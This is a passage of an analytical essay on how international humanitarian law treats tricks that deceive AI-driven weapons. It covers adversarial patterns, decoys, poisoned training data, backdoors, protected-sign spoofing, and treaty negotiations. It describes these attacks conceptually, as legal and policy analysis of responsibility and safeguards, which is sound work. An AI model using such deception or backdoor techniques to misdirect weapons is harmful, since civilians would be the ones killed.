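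These are the only direct comparisons here, and neither involves soldiers or weapons. The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases show how errors pass between people and machines, but not how often. The experiments with advice compare trained people with untrained ones, or people who have an aid with people who don't. The cadets' 8 per cent can't fairly be compared with the turtle's 82 per cent success rate, because the cadets never saw the turtle and the classifier never received bad advice.

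A better test would not be hard to design. Soldiers and a recognition model could watch the same drone footage of real launchers and decoys, first separately and then together, using decoys that neither had seen before. The separate scores would show which is easier to fool, and the joint score would show how often the soldiers follow the model when it is wrong.

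## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon causes harm

A vendor hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town. Villagers carry the figurines home past the occupying army's sentry guns, which have never mistaken a civilian for a soldier, and the guns kill dozens of the villagers. The army withdraws all the guns. Weeks later, its investigators discover that the enemy had printed the turtles with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle.

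Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law in The Hague, invented this story for the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). He based it on a real case in which a turtle fooled an image classifier. He asks who attacked the villagers. The army owned the guns and switched them on, and the enemy never touched them. If each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, both may neglect the precautions that the laws of war require of an attacker. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) proposes a test for deciding which side is the attacker.

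### Whose attack it is

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A plastic turtle isn't violent, but neither is computer code, and since cyberattacks became common, lawyers have increasingly looked at an act's effects. Effects alone would make people attackers because of consequences they could not have known about, so Kwik's test also considers what they could foresee. It works roughly like this:

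1. Establish what the trick will make the weapon do. If it is unlikely to cause death, injury or damage, it is normally just a countermeasure, like a smokescreen.
2. Establish what the people behind the trick wanted or could foresee. If they wanted the harm, or could foresee it in concrete terms, they are carrying out an attack through the other side's weapon.
3. Assign the attacker's duties to them. They must check that whatever the weapon will hit is a lawful target, reduce the danger to civilians, and call the trick off if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.
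4. Hold the weapon's owner to its own duties in any case. It must monitor the weapon, step in when something goes wrong, and make the weapon resistant to tricks it can foresee and identify.

If the trick is only a countermeasure, the people who use it must still take constant care to spare civilians, but they don't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

Suppose soldiers sew patches on their uniforms that stop an autonomous weapon from detecting them. Wearing the patches usually isn't an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers would count it as one if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity, but Kwik thinks the classification matters little because hiding adds hardly any risk for civilians. The risk may be higher with some weapons. Scaleout's software passes on whichever detection scores highest, so hiding the top target sends the drone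 to the next one, which may be a bus that the model has mistaken for a lorry.

Suppose soldiers paint barrels in a field so that drones take them for missile launchers. The soldiers don't care what the drones hit, as long as it isn't their own vehicles. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, uses the word "parry" for redirecting violence without choosing a new target, and thinks that someone who parries is not an attacker. Kwik agrees only if the consequences are too uncertain to foresee. If the field is empty, no civilian is in danger. But if the trick sends 40 munitions astray over a district where houses cover 5 per cent of the ground, the soldiers should expect about two to hit houses. They can't know which two, but under Kwik's test they still have the duties of an attacker.

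The enemy's responsibility is clearest in the case of the turtle figurines. The enemy handed them out to make the guns shoot civilians, which was an unlawful attack and possibly a war crime.

The table applies the test to these cases and three others.

| Trick | What the people behind it want or know | Is it their attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches hide soldiers | The weapon will hold its fire | Usually not |
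| Painted barrels draw fire, houses nearby | Some shots will probably hit houses | Yes |
| Turtles draw fire onto villagers | They want civilians to die | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| A pattern makes the weapon fire on its own side's tanks | They want the damage | Yes |
| Poisoned training data makes a model less accurate | They can't tell when or where the army will use it | Usually not |
| A backdoor makes a weapon misfire on cue | They choose the moment and the place | Very likely |

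Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, a hacker who intends to make a weapon fire indiscriminately takes over the attacker's duties, but one who only foresees this result does not. Kwik argues that both should be responsible when the trick exploits a weakness peculiar to AI. Even a careful owner often can't detect such a trick before the weapon fires, so the people behind it may be the only ones able to protect civilians.

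A British deception in 1944 shows how demanding Kwik's test is. Double agents sent Germany false reports about where its flying bombs were landing, to keep the bombs falling short of central London. The British could foresee that more would land on the southern suburbs. If they had done this by fooling a computer in each bomb, Kwik's test would make them the attackers of their own suburbs. They might still have acted lawfully, since an attacker may cause some civilian harm, but they would have had to justify that harm. On Boothby's view, the Germans would have remained the only attackers. Kwik's answer seems better for a commander deciding whether to use a trick, because it makes him consider the people the diverted weapon may hit, but worse for assigning blame afterwards, since the Germans had fired the bombs at a city.

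The test is also hard to apply after an incident because it depends on what people knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technology, since anyone who installs a backdoor and triggers it at a particular moment almost certainly wanted the result. But usually only the weapon's owner can examine the weapon and its records. An army whose guns malfunctioned and killed villagers would have a strong motive to claim it had found an object made to deceive them. Kwik concedes that evidence will often be missing or secret, and says his test is mainly for people who want to know their duties in advance.

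### When one AI system interferes with another

In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby considers a missile that one state fires at another. If the defender takes complete control of the missile and uses it to cause harm, there is a strong argument that the defender has become the attacker. If the defender only deflects it, the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. Boothby expects the many cases in between to be difficult.

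He also asks what happens if the deflected missile lands in a third country. Either state, or both, might then have broken the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and the answer may depend on whether they knew in advance where it would land.

In Boothby's hardest case, one state's weapon selects a target by itself, and another state's automatic defence interferes with the weapon's software, causing it to attack civilians. Boothby asks who the perpetrator is and whether criminal law can sensibly apply at all, but he does not answer either question.

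Kwik's test is hard to apply here because it depends on what somebody wanted or foresaw, and no person chose this particular interference. A court could instead consider what the officer who switched on the defence could foresee about its general behaviour. That would work if the system regularly sent missiles into towns, but not if it had never done so before. Kwik identifies a similar problem with false messages planted in a swarm, whose effects may be unpredictable even to the sender. When software only advises an officer, another question is whether it was reasonable to follow the corrupted advice.

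### A red cross that only a sensor can detect

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary's confidence "to lead him to believe" that the law protects him or requires him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. The same article permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys.

Kwik imagines soldiers whose sunglasses make an autonomous weapon classify them as Red Cross staff. Suppose the weapon holds its fire, and they walk past it and shoot the troops behind it. Whether this is perfidy depends on who "him" is:

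- On a narrow reading, only a person can believe anything or feel confidence. The weapon merely ran its program, so the soldiers used a ruse. Kwik prefers this reading.
- On a broad reading, the weapon carries out its commander's will. The commander had it programmed to spare the Red Cross, and the soldiers exploited that decision, so they deceived the commander.

The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label "Red Cross" on a screen and calls off the strike, because the trick has then deceived a person. The narrow reading therefore has the odd result that the same sunglasses could be lawful against a weapon that acts alone but unlawful against one with a supervisor.

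The soldiers may also not know why the weapon spares them. They can see that the sunglasses work, but not whether the software has labelled them "Red Cross" or "tree". Kwik thinks it would be easier to establish that they intended to abuse the law if they had aimed for the protected label.

The narrow reading fits the article's wording better, but the broad one fits its purpose. The ban on perfidy exists so that soldiers can safely respect a white flag. If it were lawful to fool machines with protected signs, armies would have a reason to program their weapons to ignore those signs, and real medics would be harmed as a result.

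Article 38 may also cover some of these cases. It forbids improper use of the red cross and other recognised protective signs and signals, whether or not anyone dies. Some of these are invisible to people, such as the radio signals and radar codes that an annex to the protocol provides for identifying medical aircraft. A combat drone that transmitted such a code would break the rule even if only a machine received it. A red cross in paint that shows up only on a thermal camera would probably break it too. But a meaningless pattern that one model labels "red cross" is not a recognised sign, so Article 38 may not apply to it.

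Kwik also considers a trick that makes a weapon detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that it cancels its attack. Using real civilians this way is a war crime, but Kwik is inclined to think the trick is not, because it puts nobody in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### What the weapon's owner must do

The laws of war place duties on a weapon's owner before the weapon is used in combat. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, lists deception among the problems for reviewers. In his example, an enemy alters a school bus so that a weapon misidentifies it as a military transport. He argues that technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable,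 predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and forbid it if those restrictions aren't enough.

This protection is weak in practice. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to carry out such reviews in 2019, and they usually keep the results secret. Buchan also thinks a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, while Australia's official guide extends the review over the weapon's whole life. The difference matters for drones that keep learning in the field. A software update may change very little in ordinary use and still contain a backdoor, so reviewers who wait for a visible change could miss it.

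Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument that can be used to conduct attacks. If Kwik is right that handing out the turtles was an attack, a state that wanted to use such turtles would presumably have to review them too.

Once the weapon is in use, its owner must take precautions in each attack, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty applies to the particular object, not its category. Deciding that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian van. A weapon might do this checking itself, but then a decoy that fools its sensor also defeats the verification the law requires.

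The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its directive on autonomy in weapons covers everything from design to use, according to the text of the January 2023 version annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Lundgren and Wood were still citing that version in November 2026. The directive addresses deception more directly than the treaty does:

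- Tests must show that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.
- A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator.
- Protection against tampering and hacking must be in proportion to the harm that could follow if an unauthorised person interfered.
- The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

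These requirements are sensible, but a weapon could meet them all and still have a hidden weakness like KataGo's. The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it and the villagers at the market can't enforce it.

### What the UN expert group left out

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a conventional weapons treaty that has 128 parties. In 2019 their expert group adopted a guiding principle that anyone developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. From 2024 to 2026 the group tried to agree on the elements of a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has no clause on spoofing, hacking or any other manipulation by an enemy.

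Several clauses would help indirectly. The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for realistic simulations, measures against automation bias, and limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. However, the clause on data deals with unintended bias, not deliberate poisoning. The draft mentions countermeasures only once, where it allows states to keep a few illegal weapons to develop defences against them.

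The final report weakened the indirect protection. The July 2026 draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered this requirement essential, according to its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some states objected that the law of war does not define these terms, so at the start of September the chair tried to save the requirement by clarifying them, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms, along with references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Dropping design and traceability matters for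 manipulation because designers decide how hard a weapon is to fool, and investigators need traceable records to find out whether deception or a software fault made it fire.

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September and recommended that the November review conference endorse it, but states did not accept new duties by doing so. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates none and that each state would conduct legal reviews in line with its existing obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

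The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, although 76 states supported doing so by then. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result minimal. A future instrument could still include a clause on manipulation, but any state could block it.

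### Prohibition, certification or supervision

The main proposals for dealing with these weapons rest on different claims about deception.

| Policy | What has to be true about deception |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Enemies will keep finding ways to turn the weapons against protected people, and neither tests nor limits on use can make the risk acceptable |
| Certification by testing | Results in tests predict how the weapon will do against an enemy who has studied it |
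| Human supervision | The supervisor has information the enemy has not falsified, enough time to use it, and the willingness to overrule the machine |

Few governments or organisations propose banning every autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants to ban those that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and not, for example, a bus that recently carried soldiers but may now carry schoolchildren. These rules would have saved the villagers, because a gun that may not target people would not fire at them because of a "rifle" label. The rules would do less to protect passengers on a bus with a pattern that makes it look like a tank.

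*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where armies may use these weapons, but denies that it can justify a blanket ban. The disagreement is partly factual, because an enemy has few chances to redirect a weapon at civilians if it targets warships in the open sea, but many if it targets gunmen in a town. A ban on both needs an argument that also applies at sea, such as Schwarz and Renic's objection to machines killing people at all.

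A prohibition could also do harm if the soldiers who replaced the machines were deceived more often than the machines were. It would require a way to check compliance, which is difficult when the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting.

Heller's certification proposal depends most directly on test results. It must account for the duty to verify each target, because certifying a weapon for use against launchers in general does not establish whether a particular object is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Heller could reply that the law requires only feasible verification, the same standard it applies to soldiers.

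Supervision has a justification that doesn't depend on error rates. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Even a supervisor who rarely catches a decoy gives the victims someone to hold accountable. But on Kwik's test, much of the responsibility for the market killings lies with the people who made the turtles, whether or not anyone was supervising the guns. It would also be unfair to blame an operator for approving a target if his screen showed only the label "rifle".
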